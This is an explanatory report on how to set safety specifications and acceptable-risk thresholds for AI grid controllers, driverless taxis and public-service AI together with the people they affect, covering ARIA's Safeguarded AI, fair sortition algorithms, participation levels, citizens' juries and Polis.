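# Setting safety requirements and acceptable risk for AI decision-support and autonomous control systems with the people they affect

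## What safety specifications and risk thresholds are, and why experts alone cannot settle them

A safety specification states precisely what an AI system must do or must never do, so that someone can check whether the system complies. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which an organisation may not deploy the system, or the system must change its behaviour. Hospitals, carmakers and electricity companies need both before they use AI where a mistake could injure someone. Specialists can supply much of the content but not all of it, because a limit on harm includes a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and those who run a system, those who profit from it and those who bear its risks often disagree about that.

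### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering and predates machine learning. Harm traditionally meant damage to people's bodies or property, and more recently has also included damage to mental health and the environment. A hazard is something that could lead to harm. A driverless car that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog creates a hazard, even if the road is empty. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, usually by multiplying the two.

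*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. The likelihood and severity of harm are at least partly measurable, but Habli treats "unacceptable" as a social notion, which always requires specifying to whom the risk is unacceptable and given what other considerations.

Even multiplying the probability of an accident by the number of deaths involves a choice about how to compare risks. A one-in-ten chance of killing one person and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing a thousand people both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Many people would still fear the second more, and no calculation can show that they are wrong.

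*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) uses "stakeholders" to mean all the organisations and individuals involved in an AI system or affected by it, directly or indirectly. This includes the system's builders and operators, but also anyone it can hurt, even someone who never chose it and has never heard of it. Each stakeholder has a risk tolerance, the amount of risk they would accept in return for stated benefits. Tolerances differ, but a threshold usually has to be the same for everyone the system affects.

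### Who can still prevent the harm

A decision-support system gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. An autonomous control system acts on the physical world, or on other machines, without anyone approving each action. Habli separates the two by how they cause harm. The software in a driverless car controls the vehicle directly, while software that advises on a diagnosis affects the patient through a clinician, who is supposed to make the final decision.

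With decision support, the clinician or engineer who receives the advice is the last person who can stop a bad outcome. This protects people only if the recipient has the time and information to disagree. A hospital that relies on the software to make up for missing staff has probably given up some of that protection. An operator who cannot find the reason for a recommendation also has poor grounds for refusing it. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, and quoted an expert who said most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

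With autonomous control, prevention has to happen earlier, and it falls to whoever wrote the specification, tested the system and built the safeguards around it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes one such arrangement. Before the controller takes an action, a checking program must establish that a simple backup controller could very probably still return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. Someone still has to decide in advance which states count as safe.

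### A grid controller that may cut people off

An AI controller might run a regional electricity grid, where supply and demand have to match from second to second. When a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops far enough, other generators shut down too, and the whole region can lose power. The controller may disconnect some customers to prevent this.

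Four parties have a stake in how it does so. The grid operator runs the controller and is responsible for the network. A hospital has backup generators, which sometimes fail to start. A factory loses a batch of product whenever the power stops without warning. Some households depend on medical equipment at home, such as a ventilator.

The controller is hypothetical, but Britain has simpler automatic equipment for the same job, which operated on 9 August 2019. According to the UK Government's *GB Power System* (2019), the operator held 1,000 megawatts of response in reserve that day and lost about 2,100 megawatts of generation. The frequency fell below the statutory limit of 49.5 hertz, and when it reached 48.8 the equipment disconnected about 973 megawatts of demand, cutting off more than a million customers. National Grid ESO, which then ran the system, described this as turning off 5% of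 the country's supply to protect the other 95%. According to Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?*, the 5% included two hospitals, Newcastle airport and a water treatment works. The disconnection came within 80 seconds of a lightning strike, which left no time to discuss who should lose power, and the regional network companies had set the equipment's parameters beforehand.

AI is moving towards this kind of work. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

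### What measurement can settle

With enough data, an engineer could answer some questions about the controller, but each of these has a related question that more data will not answer.

| Factual question | Value judgement |
|---|---|
| How likely is a regional blackout if the controller waits ten more seconds? | How likely must a blackout be before it is right to cut anyone off? |
| How often do the hospital's generators fail to start? | If they are reliable, should the hospital lose power before homes that have no backup? |
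| What does an hour without power cost the factory? | How large a loss should the factory bear to make a patient slightly safer? |
| How many homes on each line have medical equipment, and how long do the batteries last? | Should those homes have priority, or should the residents arrange their own backup? |

The items in the left-hand column are difficult in themselves. In 2019, about 600 megawatts of small local generators also went offline when the automatic equipment acted, cancelling much of the intended relief. The columns also overlap somewhat. An engineer who guesses high on an uncertain failure rate, to be careful, is also deciding who will bear the consequences if the guess is wrong.

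Governments already make judgements about whom to protect from a risk. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026) sets out how Britain would ration electricity in a long shortage, by switching areas off in turn. Some sites can apply for protection from these planned cuts, and National Grid lists major hospital facilities with emergency departments among them. Homes are not protected, even those on the Priority Services Register, a list of customers who may need extra help. National Grid advises people who depend on powered medical equipment and have no plan for a power cut to speak to their healthcare provider.

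That ranking can be defended, because a hospital has many patients in one building and it is hard to keep power on for a single house when cutting a line that feeds hundreds. A family with a ventilator at home could answer that the hospital has generators and they don't. The two sides may disagree about the rule even if they agree on every fact about the grid.

Grid engineers, doctors and economists may understand the consequences far better than the public does, but they can find the right trade-off only if one exists. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, a norm exists that the designers don't know yet, and they can learn it from data about what people want. In the second, there is no prior standard or consensus to learn until the people concerned have worked one out. They argue that safety in complex social settings is often in the second situation, which mathematics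 alone cannot resolve. Borrowing from the philosopher Ruth Chang, they call a choice "hard" when the options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that no common scale ranks them. Weighing a factory's losses against a patient's fear of the next power cut seems to be such a choice.

Many risk thresholds are uncontroversial. For example, nobody needs a public meeting to rule out a controller that blacks out a city every week. The argument that experts alone cannot settle a threshold applies where informed people still disagree.

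Habli says affected people should have a meaningful part in the decision, either directly or through representatives they trust, such as regulators. A regulator who speaks for the household with the ventilator still has to find out what that household would accept.

### A specification written as a formula

A machine needs something more exact than "don't hurt people". Dalrymple gives an example of a formal specification, which in simplified notation reads:

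P( for at least one person v: Harmed(v, AI controller) and not Harmed(v, do nothing) ) < 10⁻⁴

The requirement uses a mathematical model of the grid and the people who depend on it. For a given set of unknown conditions, such as the weather and which equipment fails, the model is run once with the AI controller acting and once with it doing nothing. The case counts against the controller if anyone is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The probability of such a case must stay below one in 10,000. Dalrymple wants a mathematical proof of this bound, because testing a sample of situations gives little evidence about situations outside the sample. The proof is only as reliable as the model, so people have to audit the model.

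Some invented figures show how much the wording matters. A power station fails, and a region of one million customers faces a 20% chance of a six-hour blackout. The controller can reduce that chance to 1% by disconnecting 50,000 customers for 40 minutes. The region has 800 households with a ventilator, 40 of them among the 50,000. Suppose a 40-minute outage injures the patient in one such household in 1,000, and a six-hour one injures the patient in one in 100.

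- If the controller does nothing, the expected number of injuries is 0.2 × 800 × 0.01 = 1.6.
- If it acts, the number is 40 × 0.001 from the short cut plus 0.01 × 800 × 0.01 from the remaining blackout risk, or 0.12 in all.

Acting prevents more than nine-tenths of the expected injuries but breaks the specification. The chance that the short power cut injures at least one of the 40 patients is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, about 3.9%. In 80% of cases no blackout would have come, so the chance that the controller injures someone who would otherwise have been fine is about 3.1%, roughly 300 times the limit. The formula counts the people the controller harms but not the people it saves.

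Some will think that is right, for the same reason that a surgeon may not injure one patient to rescue several others, while others will find it perverse. The formula also leaves open what period the limit covers. The controller fails if the limit covers a single emergency, but it passes if the limit covers an average day and such emergencies come once in ten years, because the probability then falls to about nine in a million. "Do nothing" needs a definition too, since it could mean leaving the grid uncontrolled or leaving it to the older automatic equipment. Finally, the formula counts an accident that injures one person the same as one that injures a thousand.

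### How ARIA made this a research programme

Dalrymple saw a danger in a technique that makes AI systems obey arbitrary specifications, because the specifications may not take proper account of everyone they affect. His plan became Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a public funder created by Parliament. Its original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI systems act only within agreed and provable limits. Grid balancing was among the first proposed uses.

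On 15 October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) called for proposals on the social side of the problem, offering £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA asked how representative groups could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk, which bargaining methods could deal with irreconcilable differences between stakeholders, and how to elicit societal risk curves, which plot the frequency of accidents against the number of people they kill. The call also covered the governance of the organisations that build such systems and the fair distribution of the benefits. ARIA planned a further £1 million for work on the effects on society, with a call expected around late 2026.

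ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six funded teams, two of which work directly on setting limits with the people affected. Markus Brill's team at the University of Warwick studies how to combine conflicting safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation studies how public deliberation can produce formal specifications. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads a project on AI that follows the law. The Meaning Alignment Institute is working on better formal models of society, and the Centre for Future Generations is working on the governance of AI research organisations. A team from the University of Birmingham and the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German security research institute, is looking for ways to verify safety without exposing private information.

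The programme around them then changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. Ammann's new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also gave up on early international agreement about gatekeepers, made society's resilience the main goal and put cybersecurity first among the applications.

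The strand on deliberation, bargaining and accountability remained, as did the idea of an upper limit on harm relative to doing nothing. Ammann wants specifications that come "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The new direction arguably makes this more urgent, because when AI finds the proofs and a small trusted program checks them, serious mistakes are left mainly to the specification and the assumptions behind it. In early December 2026 the only open call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page was for cybersecurity. That choice may postpone the hardest test, because securing a firewall seldom requires weighing the needs of a factory against those of a household with a ventilator.

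Setting limits with the people they affect starts with choosing who takes part and how they will deliberate. Someone then has to turn their conclusions into rules a machine can follow. This also means measuring how much risk the participants will accept, writing the thresholds as numbers and testing the system against them. When participants' answers conflict, there has to be a procedure for combining them. Finally, named people and organisations need duties before deployment and responsibility for any harm that follows.

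## Choosing who takes part

Organisers who want affected people to help set a limit on harm first have to work out who those people are. They can identify most of them by asking whom the system could hurt, who gains from it, who controls it, and who knows something the decision depends on. These questions resemble a checklist in i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022), which planners answer twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. The answers can differ. For example, a driverless taxi company may treat its engineers as the only experts when it should also consult a crossing guard, who knows more about how children run into the road outside a particular school.

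A partial list for such a taxi service might look like this.

| Group | Possible harm | Benefit | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi company | Lawsuits, lost business | Fares | Sets speeds, routes and when the car stops | Test results, failure rates |
| Passengers | Injury in a crash | Transport | Can refuse to ride | How riders behave in the car |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Injury, with no car body around them | Perhaps safer streets | None | How people really cross the road |
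| Ambulance crews | A stopped car in the way | Perhaps fewer crashes | Little | Where a delay costs most |

Pedestrians are put at risk by a self-driving car they didn't choose to use and can't switch off. Designers call them "indirect stakeholders", which *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) explains as people a system can affect even though they don't interact with it. *AI Harmonics* (2025) notes that passers-by and local communities may not even know about the harm. On a public road, indirect stakeholders could include everyone, so organisers can sensibly prioritise people by how bad the harm could be and how hard it is to avoid. Some people, such as young children, can't attend, and for them Ulrich (2022) also asks who should be a witness to their interests.

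The share of harm that falls on bystanders depends on the technology. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents and found that most of them harmed people who had not interacted with the system. They also cite an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI more broadly, which found the reverse. Databases like these miss harms that build up slowly, and reporting is patchy, so neither result is strong evidence about a particular taxi service.

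Developers often leave bystanders out even when they know about them. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who build AI systems. About 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved such people. The figures for the general public were 28% and 4%. Respondents were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. Developers, senior executives and company lawyers most often decided whom to involve. Most respondents came from a website that recruits survey participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps are large.

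### Three ways to fill the seats

Organisers can appoint representatives, open the door to anyone, or draw lots.

Appointed representatives bring expertise and can start work quickly. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a study of a city's public register of algorithms. The participants were municipal staff, ombudsmen (officials who look into complaints against the city) and civil society organisations. The researchers chose the ombudsmen and civil society organisations because they protect citizens from harm by public services. Ordinary residents were not one of the groups. Representatives may misjudge what residents would accept or put their organisation's priorities first, and whoever appoints them can leave out awkward critics.

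Open participation removes that gatekeeper but favours people with free time, confidence and strong views. A company or campaign group can also fill the meeting with its supporters. Asking people to apply doesn't solve this. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a panel on AI regulation that selects applicants for their knowledge of technology. The panel would probably be younger and better educated than the public, although older people and those with little access to technology have just as much at stake.

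A lottery makes it harder for organisers to choose the people they want, provided they follow the rules. In 2017 and 2018 an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections, which gave opponents of its recommendations a reason to question the whole body. Even a properly run lottery can include only people willing to take part, and it tends to miss very small groups.

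### From the invitation to the final draw

A mini-public is a small group that studies a question and makes recommendations. The lottery to choose its members usually has two stages. The organisers invite thousands of people at random, then choose the members from those who volunteer.

In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers have to choose which towns to contact before they can send invitations. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proposes ways to limit the number of towns while giving a larger town at least as many invitation letters as a smaller one.

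*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reports that typically only 2–5% of those invited agree to take part. Graduates accept more often than other people. Interest in the topic also affects who accepts, and shift work, childcare and illness presumably do too. A parent looking after a child on a ventilator may care a great deal about power cuts but be unable to give up several weekends.

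A simple draw among the volunteers would reproduce these biases, so organisers set quotas, a minimum and maximum number of seats for each characteristic. The 2023 brief by Flanigan and colleagues gives the example of a 100-seat climate panel. If 18% of the public are "not very concerned" about climate change, the quota for that group might be 16 to 20 seats. But if only 5% of the volunteers hold that view, a simple draw would seat about five.

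Quotas fix the composition of the panel but make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. If a group is underrepresented among the volunteers, its members need a better chance than the rest to fill the group's seats. Older selection programs added people one at a time and checked only that the panel met the quotas, which left some volunteers with almost no chance.

### How the algorithm evens out the odds

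The *Nature* team's algorithm, called LEXIMIN, first works out how likely each permissible panel should be and then draws one panel at random. A volunteer's chance is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include that person:

chance of person i = sum of p(P) over every panel P that contains i

LEXIMIN chooses the probabilities p(P) to make the lowest individual chance as high as possible. Among the solutions that do this, it then makes the second-lowest chance as high as possible, and so on.

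Flanigan and colleagues illustrate this with five volunteers for three seats. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. The quotas require exactly two young people and one old person, with at least one person of each sex. Five different panels would meet these quotas.

| Panel | Probability, older program | Probability, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
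| Alice, Bob, Ciara | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Alice, Bob, Dan | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Bob, Ciara, Dan | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Alice, Dan, Ella | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Ciara, Dan, Ella | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Ideally, five people competing for three seats would each have a 3/5 chance. The quotas prevent this because Bob and Ella must compete for a single seat, so their chances add up to 1 and the lower one can't exceed 1/2. LEXIMIN reaches that limit by giving them 1/2 each, while the older program gives Bob 2/3 and Ella 1/3. Alice, Ciara and Dan compete for the other two seats, and LEXIMIN gives each of them a 2/3 chance.

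Listing every possible panel is impossible in a real lottery, since there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to pick 100 people from 1,000. The team proved that there is always a fairest lottery that uses only a few panels. To find it, the algorithm starts with a handful of panels, computes the fairest probabilities for them, and adds the panel that would improve fairness most. It repeats the last two steps until no new panel would help.

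When run on data from ten real assemblies, the older program gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected in nine. In the largest, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be selected had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older program and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. Organisers can also make the draw public. For an assembly in Michigan, the team converted the result into 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines picked the three digits of the winning panel's number while volunteers checked how many panels they were on.

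Making volunteers' chances of selection more equal has drawbacks. LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest, and *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) identifies this as the reason it is vulnerable to manipulation. A volunteer who pretends to belong to a scarce group may greatly increase their chance of selection. LEXIMIN also uses few panels, so some combinations of people can never serve together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. This method worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries, and its panels contained roughly a tenth more distinct combinations of characteristics. But individual chances were less equal, with the lowest averaging 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A hybrid version designed to match LEXIMIN's odds kept almost all of the extra diversity but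 was slower and handled fewer of the lotteries.

All these methods equalise chances among volunteers. Someone who never opens the letter has no chance under any of them.

### Small groups with a lot to lose

The invented grid region in the previous section had 800 households with a ventilator among a million customers. A 100-seat panel drawn at random from those customers would include an average of 0.08 people from these households, and about 92% of such panels would include none. Yet a power cut could kill someone in one of these homes, while for most other customers it would be an inconvenience.

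The argument for proportional representation is still strong. If everyone's interests count equally, nobody's vote should count for more because the organisers consider their case special. Giving the ventilator households ten seats would multiply their share by 125. People on home dialysis, factory workers and small shopkeepers could then ask for extra seats too, and the organisers would again be choosing the panel they prefer.

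Quotas also work poorly for people whose disadvantages overlap. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel can have the right numbers of women and young people but too few young women. Organisers could set a quota for each combination, but *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that the number of quotas can grow exponentially until no panel can meet them all.

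A few people from ventilator households could join the discussion, or give evidence at the start, without adding to their group's share of the final vote. Another option is to hold a separate meeting for these households. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes an EU project with three pilots. One brings together people from across Europe who are deeply affected by housing insecurity. In another, in the English city of Colchester, affected communities helped to set the agenda from the start.

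When a panel is setting a safety limit, a few extra places for a group seem justified if the possible harm is severe and the group can't avoid it. These members would mainly contribute information, such as how long a ventilator's battery really lasts, and other panel members may find it harder to overlook a risk when someone who bears it is in the room. The case for giving the group extra votes is weaker because it has to overcome the argument for equal votes. Organisers would have to recruit these members separately, because ten thousand random letters would reach about eight ventilator households, and at normal response rates probably none would volunteer. Letters to homes on the Priority Services Register would work better.

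### How much power participants hold

A carefully chosen panel may still have no influence. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much decision-making power an organisation has handed over. The idea comes partly from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Here is the scale applied to a taxi company choosing a top speed outside schools.

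| Level | What participants do | Speed outside schools |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| L1 | Inform the decision | The company hears residents' advice, then decides |
| L2 | Write a decision that takes effect by default | The residents' speed applies unless the company uses a veto procedure it fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Make a binding decision | The residents' speed applies if it is lawful and feasible |
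| L4 | Make binding decisions that start automatically | Any injury to a child triggers a new panel |
| L5 | Also control when and how such panels meet | Residents' bodies decide which questions go to a panel |

A company that consults the public but keeps the final say is at L1, however representative the panel or good the discussion. If residents recommend 15 miles an hour and the company chooses 20, it has broken no promise. The company could keep its veto and still move to L2 by publishing in advance the grounds on which it might overrule the residents.

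Most corporate experiments so far are at the lower end. For Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a chatbot. It lightly edited the results and used them to train a research model, and later used one clause in training a released model. Ovadya and colleagues place this at L1, along with Meta's Community Forums. In the Industry-Wide Forum, run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, the public discusses AI agents and companies get informed opinion to use in product development. On that description, it would also be L1.

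A high level doesn't make a process fair. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 because it makes binding decisions about individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The framework therefore assesses process quality separately, including whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the organisation can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result. A process that binds a grid operator to the decision of a badly informed panel could be worse than one at L1.

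Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest where a decision burdens outsiders who can't reasonably opt out, and where the stakes are high enough to justify the expense. They suggest that such decisions may include setting the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, and AI decisions that play a large part in running utilities. The pedestrian and the household with the ventilator are both outsiders of this kind.

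### Consultation for show

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses public involvement to make a project look fair without changing it. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from short-term consultation and from long-term partnership on equal terms. Consultation can easily be done just for show, as when cities began to require workshops before approving building projects and some experts held them but ignored what people said.

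*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem back to the 1920s, when British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and described this as a form of participation. It also cites the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who argued that participation without a transfer of power lets the powerful claim they considered every side while only some sides benefit. On this view, a panel on risk thresholds could be worse than none, because a company could cite it after an accident as proof that the public had agreed.

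Some evidence from industry supports the worry. Kallina and colleagues interviewed ten of their respondents, and eight said their employer's commercial interests may conflict with what stakeholders want. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Outsiders mostly joined late, to test a prototype. None of the ten reported that intended users or affected non-users had helped choose the system's purpose.

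Both groups of critics still support participation. Birhane and colleagues want more of it, in better forms, but not as a substitute for regulation and democratic government. Sloane and colleagues would ask participants for consent and pay them, design each consultation for its setting, and use the language of justice only for lasting partnerships. Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies can improve in stages, and that a public scale makes it easier to catch those that exaggerate. Advice can also be useful without being binding. If a cyclist on the panel points out a blind corner and the company acts on it, the taxi is safer even if the company ignores the panel's other recommendations.

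That defence works for finding hazards but less well for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because a company that is free to ignore the panel's answer can't fairly present its threshold as the public's choice. Organisers can reduce this problem if, before the panel meets, they publish which questions are still open and who will respond to its recommendations in writing. For example, if the company has already decided that its cars will drive past the school, residents should know that before they start discussing how fast the cars should go.

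## How citizens' juries and online deliberation produce recommendations

Once organisers have recruited members, most mini-publics follow the same steps. The commissioner, usually a public body or a company, sets a question. Members hear witnesses, talk in small groups, draft recommendations and vote on them. The commissioner then responds. The smallest kind, a citizens' jury, often has one or two dozen members and lasts a few days. A citizens' assembly is usually larger and may run over several weekends.

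In February 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each met for five days to discuss whether AI systems should explain their decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and a patient safety research centre commissioned the juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. In spring 2026, residents of Snohomish County in Washington State spent three weekends working out how their county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes the process from the first icebreaker to the final vote.

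### The question and what it leaves out

The UK jurors had to say whether AI systems should give an explanation "even if that results in less accurate decisions". For each of four uses of AI, they chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its reasoning in full. System B was as accurate as the expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how they mattered. System C was more accurate than the expert but explained almost nothing.

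The wording implies a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Van der Veer and colleagues chose the accuracy levels to make the options clearly different, whether or not real products perform that way, and they acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. Jurors could not vote for having both, which would be the sensible choice in that situation, or for having no AI at all. One juror wrote that AI could not discern something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend, but all three options for that decision were AI systems.

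In Snohomish County, members considered how the county should use AI in its own services. They soon learned that it already used quite a lot, including cameras that read licence plates and a tool called Cora, which helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member wanted to know why the group was there at all. Others wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but the facilitators kept steering them back to county services. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, called the facilitators "very dismissive" about this. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

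Jillian Youngblood, director of Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the assembly, said facilitators had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. That is a fair defence, since recommending something to people who can't carry it out is mostly wasted effort. But the commissioner sets the scope and may have reasons to keep it narrow. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* argues that participants should be able to challenge the framing itself. For example, a taxi company that plans to ask residents only how fast its cars may pass a school could give them the first morning to add other options to its list, such as taking another street.

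### Witnesses and small groups

The UK organisers had three outsiders with no stake in the outcome check the scenarios, presentations and activities for bias towards accuracy or explanation. Some witnesses argued for a position and others gave a neutral account. The jurors then split into groups of three or six, listed each system's advantages and disadvantages on flip charts, marked the ones that mattered most to them, and cast their 36 votes anonymously.

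| Decision | A: least accurate, full explanation | B: in between | C: most accurate, almost no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Predicting reoffending | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons are as useful as the totals. On kidney transplants, a group in Coventry compared a match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came up. On recruitment, jurors gave accuracy less weight because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. They also thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. Doctors might have answered the medical questions differently. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but they were not asked how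 much accuracy they would give up for it.

The gap between medicine and the other fields may be partly due to the choice of witnesses. For the medical scenarios, they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other scenarios, the witnesses were people who would use the system, such as recruitment agency staff, and jurors didn't hear from a rejected applicant or a defendant. The researchers list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for anyone relying on the comparison.

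Snohomish County's assembly had a different problem with witnesses. Members heard from academics, AI company leaders and a visiting former prime minister of Norway, but not from county staff. A spokeswoman said the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Nate Nehring, a councilmember who sponsored the project, had suggested sending people from the IT department, and several members also wondered why they couldn't question the people whose work they were writing rules for. An organiser could probably have let members question staff and still protected the assembly's independence by inviting staff to answer factual questions and asking them to leave before the discussion.

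The facilitators also had members act out scenes. In one, a caller reported a heart attack to an automated phone system that failed to identify how serious it was. Acting may well help people imagine being the caller, but it doesn't show them how often such a system fails, and people remember a dramatic failure more easily than many routine successes.

### Drafting and voting

On the second weekend the members wrote proposals, stuck them to the classroom walls and commented on each other's with sticky notes. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an audited error rate above 15%. Others thought the limit should be closer to 5%.

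This discussion of a risk threshold by the people it would affect shows what a panel needs from its experts. Suppose an emergency tool screens 1,000 calls, of which 20 are cardiac arrests. If it misses all 20 and handles every other call correctly, its error rate is 2%, and it passes under either proposal. The members would have needed an expert to tell them that one overall rate mixes harmless errors with fatal ones. Then they could have argued about how many cardiac arrests the tool may miss, which was the number that mattered.

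On the last day the members voted anonymously by phone. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 did. Those with between 50% and 80% went into the final report under the weaker label of "broad support". A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job got 79%. If all 29 members KNKX counted voted on it, 23 supported it, and one more supporter would have been enough for it to pass.

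Sources disagree about the size of the assembly. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents began work on the weekend of 2 May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* and KNKX both give 29. Both figures could be right if 11 people dropped out, but losing more than a quarter of the group would be enough to upset the balance that the selection was meant to achieve.

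### What the commissioners could act on

The county could adopt some of the 35 recommendations as they stand, as ordinary office policy. For example, the assembly wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer a resident's email, and the county to tell residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system. An auditor could check the email disclosures by comparing a sample of emails with the software's records.

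The recommendation that humans should always make the final decision is harder to apply, because an emergency operator who accepts all of Cora's suggestions isn't really deciding. The assembly also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. One member, Mhindra Lukka, wanted the board to classify each system by risk and plan the audits. That leaves much of the work on risk limits to a smaller permanent group. This is sensible for technology that changes every few months, but the county has to decide again who gets a seat.

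The county council had voted 3–1 to use the process, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, and had promised beforehand to receive the proposals and respond to them. This is L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, which means the council may ignore the advice. The members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of their work a few days later. This recognition fell well short of adoption, though councilmembers have said they will consider writing the recommendations into law. It is unclear which of the 35 recommendations, if any, have become county policy.

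The UK juries had a more definite effect. Their findings informed guidance on explaining AI decisions by the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context in which they use a system. The researchers concluded that a single rule giving everyone an explanation in all circumstances might go against what citizens want. But a hospital can't use the votes to work out how much accuracy an explanation is worth. The jurors compared three fixed packages, so the votes don't show whether they would have given up one percentage point of accuracy for a full explanation, or five. Finding out requires the methods for measuring risk tolerance covered in a later section.

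### Mapping opinions with Polis

Software can collect views from thousands of people, compared with the few dozen who fit in a room. Polis, an open-source platform, does this by removing almost all conversation. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements, but they can't reply. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then places people who voted alike near each other on a map and divides the map into opinion groups.

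The most useful result is a list of statements that every group supports. For each group, Polis calculates

(number who agree + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2)

and multiplies the results for all the groups together. The extra 1 and 2 keep a handful of early votes from producing an extreme score. Because the score is a product, a statement that one group rejects does badly however popular it is elsewhere.

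Suppose that 200 customers of the invented electricity grid fall into a group of 150 and a group of 50. "Cut off factories before homes" has the support of 140 people in the large group and 10 in the small one. "Publish the order of disconnection in advance" has the support of 105 people in the large group and 35 in the small one.

| Statement | Overall support | Large group | Small group | Score |
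|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories before homes | 75% | 141/152 | 11/52 | 0.20 |
| Publish the order | 70% | 106/152 | 36/52 | 0.48 |

A simple majority vote would rank the first statement higher, while Polis ranks the second well above it. This protects the smaller group, but it also favours statements that avoid the dispute. Customers can agree to publish a list without agreeing on who should be at the top. *Habermolt* (2026) describes the strength of Polis as showing how people disagree instead of reducing their views to one consensus statement, and Polis is most useful to organisers who read its results that way.

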